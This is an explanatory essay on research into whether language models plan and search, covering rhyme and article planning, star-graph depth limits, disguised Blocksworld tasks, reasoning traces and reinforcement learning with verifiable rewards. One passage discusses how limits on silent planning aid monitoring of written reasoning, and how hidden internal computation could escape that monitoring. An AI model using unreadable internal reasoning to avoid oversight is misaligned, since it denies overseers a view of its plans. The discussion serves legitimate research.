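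When Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025). They also injected a feature for "green", and Claude wrote lines that led up to that word. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only at the line-break token.

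The planned word also changed the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated other features that promote comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". In another poem, a second line about "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green" after the injection. The experiment therefore meets both conditions. Hanna and Ameisen describe it as the only work before theirs with causal evidence of latent planning in a language model.

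The researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or Claude may not always plan. The planning they found also covered a short distance, since the second line of a couplet has around seven words and the plan they could identify was just the last word.

### "An accountant"

To see how such planning depends on a model's size, Hanna and Ameisen studied five models in Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). In the simplest task, the models continued a phrase such as "Someone who handles financial records is", for which the natural answer is "an accountant". A model has to choose the noun, or at least its first sound, before it can choose "an" over "a". The full set contained 458 professions and objects, 105 of which required "an".

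All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest wrote it everywhere. Larger models did better where "an" was correct, but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of those cases right. In that model, features for accountants activated features that promote "an".

The researchers then changed the features that represented the planned noun. When a model had answered correctly, setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. This worked even in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they had a weak version of the same mechanism. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. None of these changes had much effect where the right article was "a", which the models were more likely to produce anyway.

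One objection is that a model may store "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case the noun doesn't have to guide the article. A second task makes this less likely. After reading that there were five dogs and four of them left, a model has to write "there is 1", and "is 1 dog" is a much less plausible stored phrase. The same kinds of intervention worked on this task. Smaller models made mistakes like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but they didn't use its result early enough to choose the right verb.

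In a third task, choosing between the Spanish articles *el* and *la*, the models seldom activated features for the planned noun, and changing the ones they did activate had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan piece by piece, for common tasks where planning reduces prediction errors, rather than learning one mechanism for every task.

### Couplets in open models

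Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead than choosing an article does, and the Qwen-3 models planned much less than Claude on this task. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines and had each model write a second one. The largest model they examined internally, with 14 billion parameters, rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of planning.

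A test for backward planning used lines that a model had written with and without the intervention. The last word of each line was removed, and the model completed both versions while being steered towards the new rhyme. If the model had been preparing for that rhyme, the line written under the intervention should have made it easier to reach. But the model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either version.

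The internal evidence suggests a simpler method. The model starts the second line mostly without planning how it will end. As the end approaches, features that detect this cause the model to copy the rhyme sound from the first line, and it then picks a word with that sound. In a few couplets, though, the 14-billion-parameter model seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", shortly before writing it.

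Other open models mostly look back in the same way. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict a couplet's rhyming word from the activations at the line break, and this became easier as models got larger in all three families. On ordinary text, though, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. So even by the lenient standard of decoding, these models showed foresight in couplets but not in ordinary text.

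Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used the information. They took a couplet whose first line ended in "fright" and replaced the activations at the line break with those from a version that ended in "fear". If the activations there controlled the rhyme, the second line should rhyme with "fear". They did this for five pairs of words, with twenty samples each.

Only the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, passed this test. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer, the model's second line took the new rhyme 67% of the time. For the other 13 models, the figure was between 0% and 7%. Replacing the activations at the rhyming word itself worked in most of them, producing the new rhyme 76% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 75% in Llama 3.1 70B. These models keep using information from that word as they generate the line, although a probe can also detect the rhyme at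 the line break.

In the Gemma model, the position that controls the rhyme changes from the rhyming word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads, components that copy information from one position to another. Altering only what these heads copied from the rhyming word to the line break changed the rhyme 57% of the time. It isn't clear why this model works differently from the others. Size doesn't seem to explain it, since Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large. The experiment measured only whether the rhyme changed, so it provides evidence about the first condition but not the second.

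Not every model that can rhyme plans ahead as Claude does. Nainani and colleagues gave Claude's carrot prompt to Google's small Gemma-2-2B. Gemma produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but its features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

### How many steps can a model plan silently?

Articles and rhymes involve a single target word, whereas a plan usually has several interdependent steps. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), Xu, Jettkant and Ruis measured how many such steps a model can work through in one forward pass, using a puzzle whose difficulty they could set exactly.

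The puzzle is a star graph, in which several branches of equal length extend from one central point. In this example, the centre is 5 and the target is 2:

```
        12 --- 3 --- 9
       /
      5 --- 7 --- 14 --- 2   (target)
       \
        11 --- 6 --- 8
```

The model receives the connections as pairs of numbers in random order, not as a drawing. An example is "14 2, 5 11, 3 9, 7 5, 6 8, 12 3, 5 12, 11 6, 7 14", with 5 given as the centre and 2 as the target. The model must output the first point on the way from the centre to the target, which here is 7. The most efficient method is to work backwards from the target. The only connection from 2 leads to 14, the other connection from 14 leads to 7, and 7 connects to the centre. This takes three steps, one for each link in the branch.

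The design rules out the usual shortcuts. The branches all have the same length and shape, so nothing near the centre indicates the right one. The numbers are random, so a model can't learn that 7 tends to be correct. Xu and colleagues ask only for the first point, because after that the model could follow the branch without looking ahead. They also leave out branches of length two, where the answer is the point next to the target.

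A model that names one of the centre's *k* neighbours at random will be right with probability 1/*k*. Xu and colleagues therefore convert accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. With five branches, an accuracy of 60% gives a skill of 0.5. The graphs tested had two, three, four, five or ten branches. A model's ceiling is the greatest depth at which it beats chance for at least one of these branch counts, with a result that guessing would produce less than once in 100,000 tries. A model can therefore fail most of the puzzles at its ceiling depth.

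In the main experiments, each model trained on puzzles of a single depth and received only the correct answers. It had to discover the whole procedure at once because it couldn't learn the three-step puzzle first and extend its method to four steps.

| Model | Training on the puzzle | Ceiling in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 examples, from scratch | 3 |
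| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 examples | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 examples | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 examples | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 examples | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None, but three solved examples in each prompt | 7 |

OpenAI doesn't let customers train GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning and with its written reasoning switched off. It managed seven steps, which is impressive next to the other models but a small gain over a network with 1.6 million parameters, given how much larger GPT-5.4 must be. Size helped much more with the number of branches than with the number of steps. The small transformer couldn't handle ten branches even at three steps, while every fine-tuned language model could. GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three steps, which have 31 points, but failed on graphs with two branches of six steps, which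 have 13.

During training, the models first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. Some then jumped to nearly perfect answers, while others never got past guessing, and the small transformer memorized its training examples instead. Qwen3-32B learned the five-step puzzle with four or five branches but stayed at chance with two, three or ten. This looks more like training sometimes finding a method and sometimes missing it than like a gradual loss of ability.

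The models could also carry out more steps than they could discover in training. No model trained directly on six, seven or eight steps beat chance, but models that had learned on five-step puzzles beat chance on puzzles of up to eight steps. When they failed on deeper puzzles, they often named a point on the correct branch but too far from the centre, as if they had started working backwards and run out of steps.

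The small transformer's attention patterns also suggest that it works backwards. Its lower layers attended to the target, and higher layers attended to points progressively closer to the centre. Among the puzzles with more branches, this pattern appeared only in those it had solved.

When Xu and colleagues trained language models to write out the path from the target back towards the centre, the models solved twenty-step puzzles almost perfectly after about 20 training updates. These models could write down intermediate results, but they were also trained on data that showed which steps to take. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement from five steps to twenty came from writing alone.

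A further experiment partly separated the two. Xu and colleagues first taught the small transformer to write out the steps, then removed them one at a time so that it had to do more of the work internally. It learned to solve six-step puzzles with two branches without writing any steps, twice the depth it had discovered unaided. With three or more branches, it still couldn't get past three steps.

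### Is the limit in the layers or in the training?

Two earlier studies of similar puzzles reached opposite conclusions. In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan reported that transformers trained to predict the next token completely failed to find the path. In 2025, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers that could search at least 15 steps ahead with almost perfect accuracy, without writing out the steps.

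Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Saparov and colleagues mixed shallow and deep puzzles, so a model could learn an easy case and then handle a slightly harder one by repeating the same operation one more time. Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't include this range of difficulty, and they didn't examine the shallow depths at which Xu and colleagues found some success.

If this is right, a transformer's layers can carry out a much longer search than ordinary training on one depth will produce. The longer search is hard to learn because a network that has learned two steps of a five-step method still gives wrong answers, so gradient descent does little to preserve those steps. The small transformer's results support this, since increasing its layers from 8 to 16 or 32 didn't raise its ceiling of three.

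It is less clear which kind of training better represents real language models. Human text contains problems of every depth, from one-step inferences to long proofs, so pretraining could provide a progression of depths like the one in Saparov and colleagues' experiment. If so, the fixed-depth ceilings are too low for real models. But GPT-5.4, which had gone through pretraining and much further training, still failed at eight steps on an unfamiliar puzzle, so any silent planning it had learned elsewhere didn't transfer to that puzzle beyond seven steps.

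The amount of training data also differed between models. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 examples because of the expense, and they acknowledge that more might have raised the limit of its performance. They think this is unlikely, because more data hadn't helped the open models and the failures were so abrupt. They had no way to train the newest model they tested, from March 2026, on the puzzle.

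Xu and colleagues see their result as encouraging for developers who monitor written reasoning, because a model that can't plan many steps silently has to write them down. But that limit depends on how developers train their models. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a method in which a model extends its internal states several steps ahead before it chooses a token. The method improved performance on planning puzzles such as Sudoku. The training is expensive, but it gives a model extra sequential steps that nobody can read as text.

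### Look-ahead in game-playing networks

Research on games confirms that ordinary training can produce internal planning. Nainani and colleagues summarize two examples. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, whose policy network played respectable chess without tree search. They found representations of the best moves up to three moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. In 2025, Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a warehouse. They found that its internal states encoded the sequence of box movements needed to solve the puzzle.

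The Sokoban player learned by reinforcement, without a built-in planning routine, and planning evidently helped it earn rewards. Such networks practice intensively at a single game, where a careless early move often ruins the rest.

In pretraining, a language model faces much less pressure of this kind. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there, so failing to plan ahead makes only that one prediction worse. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may encourage more planning, because the model then has to continue from the tokens it chose earlier, but they didn't test this.

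### Aiming at a word and comparing plans

A network that commits to "rabbit" and then writes a line leading up to it is planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition. But it could do this without considering any other ending. Search also requires competing candidates and scores for choosing between them, and there is less evidence for these.

Claude had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, so it had at least two candidate endings. It may have chosen "rabbit" because it fits better with a carrot, which could count as scoring the candidates. But the choice could equally reflect how often people write about rabbits after mentioning carrots. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the better ending is also the more typical one.

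Nainani and colleagues found a clearer case of competition in code. They examined Gemma-2-2B on 60 simple programming tasks that its instruction-tuned version could solve. By their criteria, the model planned for a later token in 13 tasks and improvised in 11, and the other 36 were inconclusive. One of the 13 asked for the *n*th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers, which is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Well before writing the formula, the model had features that promoted the "2" in the last factor. Suppressing these features made it write a different function instead of the formula, and that function failed the tests.

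The base version of the same model also had features for that "2", but it had features for a minus sign from a wrong formula too, and it wrote the wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the right one. The network therefore held the beginnings of two plans, and one displaced the other. There is no sign that it checked either formula against the task. It behaved as one would expect if the more strongly activated option simply determines the output, which is closer to sampling than to search.

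Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for rival plans more systematically. They trained small language models to find a path between two points in a network containing two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When a model found one correct path, they checked whether its activations before answering also carried information about the other correct one.

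They measured this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables *A* and *B*, it is

I(*A*; *B*) = sum over all *a* and *b* of P(*a*, *b*) × log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

and it is zero if the variables are unrelated. Raw activations have too many dimensions for this calculation, so the researchers first compressed them into a small set of codes. In models trained on ordinary next-token prediction, the activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths had four points. With six points, the ratio fell to 1.45.

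These models evidently kept some trace of an alternative they didn't use. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they didn't test the effect of changing the activations. A model that marks every point connected to both ends would leave traces of both correct paths, even if it never compared them. Since both paths were correct, the task also didn't require the models to work out which was better.

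The star graphs have a goal and random labels, so a model can't succeed by repeating what people typically write. But the method that works backwards from the target follows the only available connection at each step, so it never visits the other branches. The deepest silent planning that Xu and colleagues observed may therefore involve no comparison between plans.

An experiment showing that a language model searches silently, in the sense relevant to unusual plans, would need at least two workable plans, with the less typical one better. It would also have to show that the model's internal estimate of each plan's quality determines its choice. In the ferry example, researchers might find a representation of the thirty-minute crossing, change it to sixty minutes, and see whether the model switches to the tunnel. None of these language-model experiments included such a test. The ceilings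 on star graphs don't settle the question either, because comparing three travel times takes few sequential steps, and large models handle many branches at once better than they handle long ones.

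## Is a model that reasons in writing searching?

Written reasoning removes the limit that the number of layers puts on silent planning, because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. A 64-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 64,000 layers in sequence. But each token carries only a little information back to the first layer, at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, if the model chooses from about 100,000 tokens. The model therefore has to break its work into intermediate results that fit into words and numbers.

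Such text has room for everything a search needs. In the game of Countdown, players combine given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing until they reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 4, 6, 7 and 25, the target is 147, and the player must use each number exactly once. A model might write something like this invented trace:

| Text | What it does |
|---|---|
| "25 × 7 = 175." | Proposes a candidate |
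| "That's 28 too many." | Evaluates it against the target |
| "Can I make 28 from 4 and 6?" | Sets a subgoal |
| "4 + 6 = 10, 4 × 6 = 24, 6 − 4 = 2. No." | Proposes and rejects three candidates |
| "So 25 × 7 is a bad start." | Backtracks |
| "147 is 7 × 21. Can I make 21?" | Works backwards from the target |
| "25 − 4 = 21, but that leaves the 6." | Proposes, evaluates and rejects |
| "25 × 6 = 150, which is 3 too many." | Proposes and evaluates |
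| "7 − 4 = 3, so 25 × 6 − (7 − 4) = 147." | Reaches a subgoal and verifies the answer |

There are at most 3,888 ways to combine four numbers, and a computer can try them all instantly. The trace contains only a handful of attempts, because the size of each miss suggests what to try next. As written, the trace is a search, because it contains candidates that are kept or dropped based on scores tied to a goal. Real traces are longer and messier, and it isn't obvious that the text produces the answer.

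### Where the habits come from

Some base models have these habits before any reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for four of them in Countdown: backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and working backwards from the target. Of two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B showed all four much more often than Llama-3.2-3B. The far larger Llama-3.1-70B showed them more often than the small Llama but still seldom backtracked.

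The difference affected how much the models improved with training. Both started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

To test whether the habits were responsible, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown reasoning that they had prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write. After fine-tuning on examples that included backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen did. It improved just as much when every example reached a wrong answer, as long as the reasoning had the right form. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left it at 30% to 35%, so extra length alone was not enough.

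Gandhi and colleagues also checked 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there. When they trained Llama on documents selected for the four habits and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers, it again caught up with Qwen. A matching set of documents without the habits had little effect. The experiments used 3-billion-parameter models playing one game, but they show that a model can learn from what people wrote how to search.

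In that sense the search procedure is typical of humans, but the plans it finds don't have to be. For example, comparing arrival times is an ordinary way to reason, and it leads to the unusual plan of taking the ferry.

### Searching and wandering

A trace can contain all the right moves and still be a poor search. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, proposed a formal standard. They describe a problem by its set of possible states, a rule for which states lead directly to which, a starting state and a set of goal states. A trace is a sequence of states, and it counts as systematic exploration if it meets three conditions:

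1. Validity: every step follows the rule.
2. Effectiveness: the trace reaches at least one goal.
3. Necessity: every state in the trace helps to reach a goal or to rule out a dead end.

A systematic search can fail many times before it succeeds, since ruling out a dead end is progress, but it must not try the same thing twice.

The tested models often broke these conditions. One puzzle was to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, for instance as 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19. Alibaba's QwQ-32B alternated between two ideas about 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. In other cases, models skipped parts of the search space, went back to the wrong decision point, miscalculated, or gave a final answer that contradicted their own reasoning.

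Lu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why such lapses can go unnoticed. Suppose a solution lies *d* yes-or-no decisions deep in a tree, there are *m* solutions, and at each decision the model keeps the branch it needs with probability *q*. Its chance of finding at least one solution is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − *q*<sup>*d*−1</sup>)<sup>*m*</sup>

With *q* = 0.95 and ten solutions, the chance is 99.995% at a depth of 10, 99% at 20, 57% at 50 and 6% at 100. The formula treats the paths to different solutions as independent, although paths in a real tree share branches. But it shows how a careless searcher can look almost perfect on a benchmark of short problems.

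To measure this directly, they asked six models to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated elements. As the number of orderings grew, all six models, including OpenAI's o3, found a smaller share of them, and the share fell faster for the smaller models.

This standard is much stricter than the definition of search, which a wandering searcher still meets by generating candidates and using a goal to choose between them. Most people who play Countdown would fail the standard too, because they forget what they have tried. Listing every ordering also tests completeness, whereas a planner usually needs only one good plan. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the failure rates are out of date, but the list of ways in which written search goes wrong is still useful. A transformer has no built-in record of the states it has visited, so it has to detect repetitions by rereading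 its own text.

### How much of the path is fixed at the start?

A model might also work out its whole line of reasoning silently before writing it out, in which case the visible search would only report something already settled. To test this, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on the activations at each point in a written trace to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the length of the reasoning. They used 12 kinds of task and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning.

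One task was to decide whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The whole sequence is in the prompt, so the answer is fixed before the model writes anything. The smaller model counted through the digits in writing, and these are the probe's results just after each of the last four:

| Digits still to count | Probability the probe gave the right answer |
|---|---|
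| 3 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.97 |

Guessing would give 0.5. The same happened with a puzzle about whether two points lie on the same loop, where the answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. Both models also did little better than chance on these two tasks without written reasoning.

On general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe could often guess the answer from the first few tokens. But its guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, which suggests that the model had a tentative answer, not a finished plan. The exact wording was even less predictable. For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy fell for later ones. The probes could predict the length of the reasoning only where it depended on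 the length of the input.

A probe can miss information the network stores in some other form, so these results don't prove the plan is absent. They are consistent with the star-graph puzzles, where models could follow only a few links without writing out their steps. On problems with many dependent steps, the model seems to work out its plan as it writes.

### Planning puzzles in disguise

The most direct behavioural test of whether a model searches or recalls is to rename everything in a familiar puzzle. In Blocksworld, a puzzle AI researchers have used since the 1970s, labelled blocks stand in towers on a table. A hand moves one block at a time, always from the top of a tower, until the blocks form a required arrangement. The solver receives a formal list of the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes.

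Replacing "stack", "block" and "table" with meaningless strings leaves every state, legal move and solution the same. A classical planner, a program that uses the legal moves to search through states, does exactly as well as before because it treats names as arbitrary labels. A model trained on thousands of human discussions of stacking blocks loses the cues that the familiar words provided.

Early models did badly even when Blocksworld kept its original names. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and BLOOM solved none of the tasks with five blocks. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model that was trained specifically to write plans and then tested on a renamed Blocksworld. None of its plans were valid. It tended to ignore the new vocabulary and write actions from the original puzzle, as a sampler would if the situation resembled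 one it knew.

OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length in writing, did better. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), it solved 247 of 600 tasks in a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, and 224 of 600 when the names were random. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 in both versions, taking about a quarter of a second per task.

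Models have since caught up. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 newly generated tasks from eight puzzles used in a planning competition. The tasks are far harder than the early tests, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The classical planner Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of that competition, got 30 minutes per task.

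| Planner | Solved with original names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces show that it often recognized a disguised puzzle from its structure alone, for example identifying the box-pushing game Sokoban when every word was random. It did so consistently for four of the eight puzzles and never for the other four. Corrêa and colleagues' results by puzzle show that it solved seven fewer tasks in each group when the puzzles were disguised, falling from 104 to 97 on those it recognized and from 141 to 134 on those it didn't. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost more on the puzzles it didn't recognize. However, Google shows users only summaries of Gemini's reasoning,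 so the model may have recognized more than the traces show.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports something similar for Qwen3-32B, which needed a larger reasoning budget when the names were misleading. Longer written reasoning can apparently make up for much of the missing familiarity.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly, as a problem about attaching and detaching the nodes of a graph, with no towers or stacking. Gemini 3 Pro still found plans, but it began to fail earlier, at around 90 goal blocks, and failed consistently after 150. Two classical planners stopped finding plans at about 25 goal blocks in the ordinary version, but they had only 60 seconds per task.

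Weaker models still depend heavily on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, replacing more of the names each time. It solved 27 with the original names, 19 with half of them replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. The model is from 2024, and the prompt told it to return only the list of actions, so it had little chance to reason in writing.

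### What a drop under renaming shows

Renaming doesn't change the search problem, so any drop in performance must come from losing something the original names supplied. The names might have cued a remembered plan, hinted at a strategy (the word "unstack" suggests what to do with a block that is in the way), or made the rules easier to follow. In Debnath and colleagues' experiment, the additional failures were malformed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. A solver makes such mistakes when it loses track of the rules, which can happen just as easily whether it is searching or sampling. People would probably also do worse if every block and action had a name like "xq7". So a drop shows that a model relies on familiar words, but it doesn't show that the model isn't searching.

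A high score on renamed tasks doesn't show that a model is searching either, because the model can recognize a puzzle's structure under any name and then apply a standard procedure. In Blocksworld, the Gemini models often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, a well-known strategy that always works but can waste moves. Although nobody has ever written out the resulting plan for 477 blocks, it is the plan a person would be likely to propose.

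The length of the reasoning also suggests that the model wasn't weighing many alternatives. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. A solver that weighed alternatives would usually need more tokens per step for longer plans, because the possibilities multiply. A 20-step plan with two options at each step has about a million possible sequences, but 47 tokens per step comes to only 940 tokens. The researchers describe the process as a search algorithm running inside the model's text, but most of their tasks split into independent parts, one tower at a time, and the model mainly had to trace which blocks lay on top of the one it needed.

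When each tower held two goal blocks, so that the parts of the problem affected each other, Gemini still produced valid plans for about 58% of tasks, as it had before. But the share of tasks it solved with a shortest possible plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. (Even the 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the model tracks the optimum almost perfectly.) Gemini seems to have a good procedure for one kind of problem and a rougher one for similar problems. If it had been searching by comparing whole plans, it would have detected some of the unnecessary steps.

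Tasks with no solution may distinguish search from sampling better than renaming does. A thorough search would rule out every option, while a model that samples plausible plans would still write one. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) included ten impossible tasks among 50. The four models tested recognized that a task was impossible in fewer than 10% of attempts, although the best setup solved 78% of the possible tasks. At least one of the models was old and small, and a model can search sensibly without being able to rule out every option, but the result fits a model that starts writing a plan without checking whether the task can be solved.

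### Are the written steps the computation?

Several of these experiments suggest that the written steps help models solve long problems. Accuracy on the counting task drops to chance without them, and the answer becomes readable only when the count is complete. Llama didn't benefit from placeholder tokens, even though they allow the same number of forward passes. If the text only described silent planning, its content shouldn't matter so much.

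On easy questions the written reasoning matters less. Xu, Yu and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after five tokens of reasoning whenever a probe already showed a confident answer, and had it answer immediately. This cut the reasoning short on 16% of commonsense questions and 12% of general-knowledge questions. The model's average accuracy over all tasks hardly changed, so it didn't need the rest of the reasoning to reach the answer in those cases.

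Even when the written reasoning is necessary, it can leave out part of the search. Early in its training on Countdown, Qwen-2.5-3B evaluated its attempts in words, writing, for example, that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later it just tried one combination after another until one was right. It must still have been checking each result against the target, because it stopped at a correct one, but the check now happened within the forward pass and was not written out.

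In longer plans, a model could similarly drop a candidate before writing it down. The trace would then show a search among three options, but not how the model arrived at those three. This may well be common, since one forward pass can compare several short options at once, but none of these experiments measured it.

### Can one model's search leave the human repertoire?

When a model reasons in writing, the same network generates and scores the plans, and it learned mostly from text that people wrote. Whether this search can reach plans that people would rarely propose depends mainly on how the network scores those plans.

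Proposing options is the smaller obstacle, since a model can usually list ones that it would seldom give as its only answer. Ordinary steps can also produce a new result. For example, each line of the Countdown trace is something a schoolchild might write, but the final expression may never have been written before.

Scores vary more. In Countdown, a model evaluates a candidate by doing the arithmetic and comparing the result with the target, and the answer doesn't depend on how many people have tried that combination. The same is true of checking whether a block is clear or a ferry arrives at half past eight. When the model can reliably carry out the steps needed to check a goal, its search can favour a plan that hardly anyone would propose.

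Many goals don't break down into such steps. A model judging whether a negotiation strategy will work can only draw on what it has learned about negotiations, and a familiar strategy may seem better because it is familiar. Even a slight preference for the familiar can make a search choose a worse option. Suppose the model estimates the three crossing times correctly but then subtracts a little from each for familiarity, in proportion to the logarithm of the route's popularity. The bridge is 9,500 times as common as the ferry, which is 13.2 doublings, and it takes 20 minutes longer. If each doubling subtracts more than about a minute and a half, the model chooses the bridge, even though it listed the ferry and estimated its crossing time correctly.

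Evidence is mixed on how well models evaluate their own plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' criticism of their own plans made the plans worse, while reliable outside checkers made them better. In their own tests, prompts that told a model to branch, criticize and revise used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a plain request, with no clear gain. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports improvements from self-criticism, including on Blocksworld with deceptive names. These puzzles are an easy case for self-evaluation because a plan either follows the rules or it doesn't. They also can't show whether models prefer familiar plans, because the validators accept any plan that reaches the goal, familiar or not.

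## Does reinforcement learning add new plans or make existing ones likelier?

An outside check that accepts any working plan can correct a model's bias toward familiar ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the results of such checks to update the model's weights, so it could lead a model to generate plans that people seldom think of. But it can only reward plans that the model has generated.

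### One update, step by step

Most of the experiments below use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, one update has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16, by ordinary sampling.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
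4. The program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become likelier and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +3.87. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one, and the formula doesn't include how conventional the attempt was. However, some developers add a penalty for drifting from the base model, and this penalty favours plans that were already likely.

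The reward applies to the whole attempt, and nobody marks which steps earned it. But the comparison within the group supplies some of this information, as Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, point out. For any feature of an attempt, such as a particular step, the overall push is proportional to

(share of successes with the feature) − (share of failures with the feature)

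If a step appears in 2 of the 4 successful attempts and 9 of the 12 failed ones, the difference between the two rates is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so training makes the step less likely. A program that only imitated the successful attempts would have copied the step.

### When every attempt fails

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and the rewards from this problem leave the weights unchanged. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies these groups as a blind spot of RLVR, because the model learns nothing from the problems that most need a new approach.

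Suppose the checker rewards any plan that gets the driver across the bay by 8:35. Only the ferry does, and the model generates that plan once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − 0.9999<sup>16</sup>, or 0.16%.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

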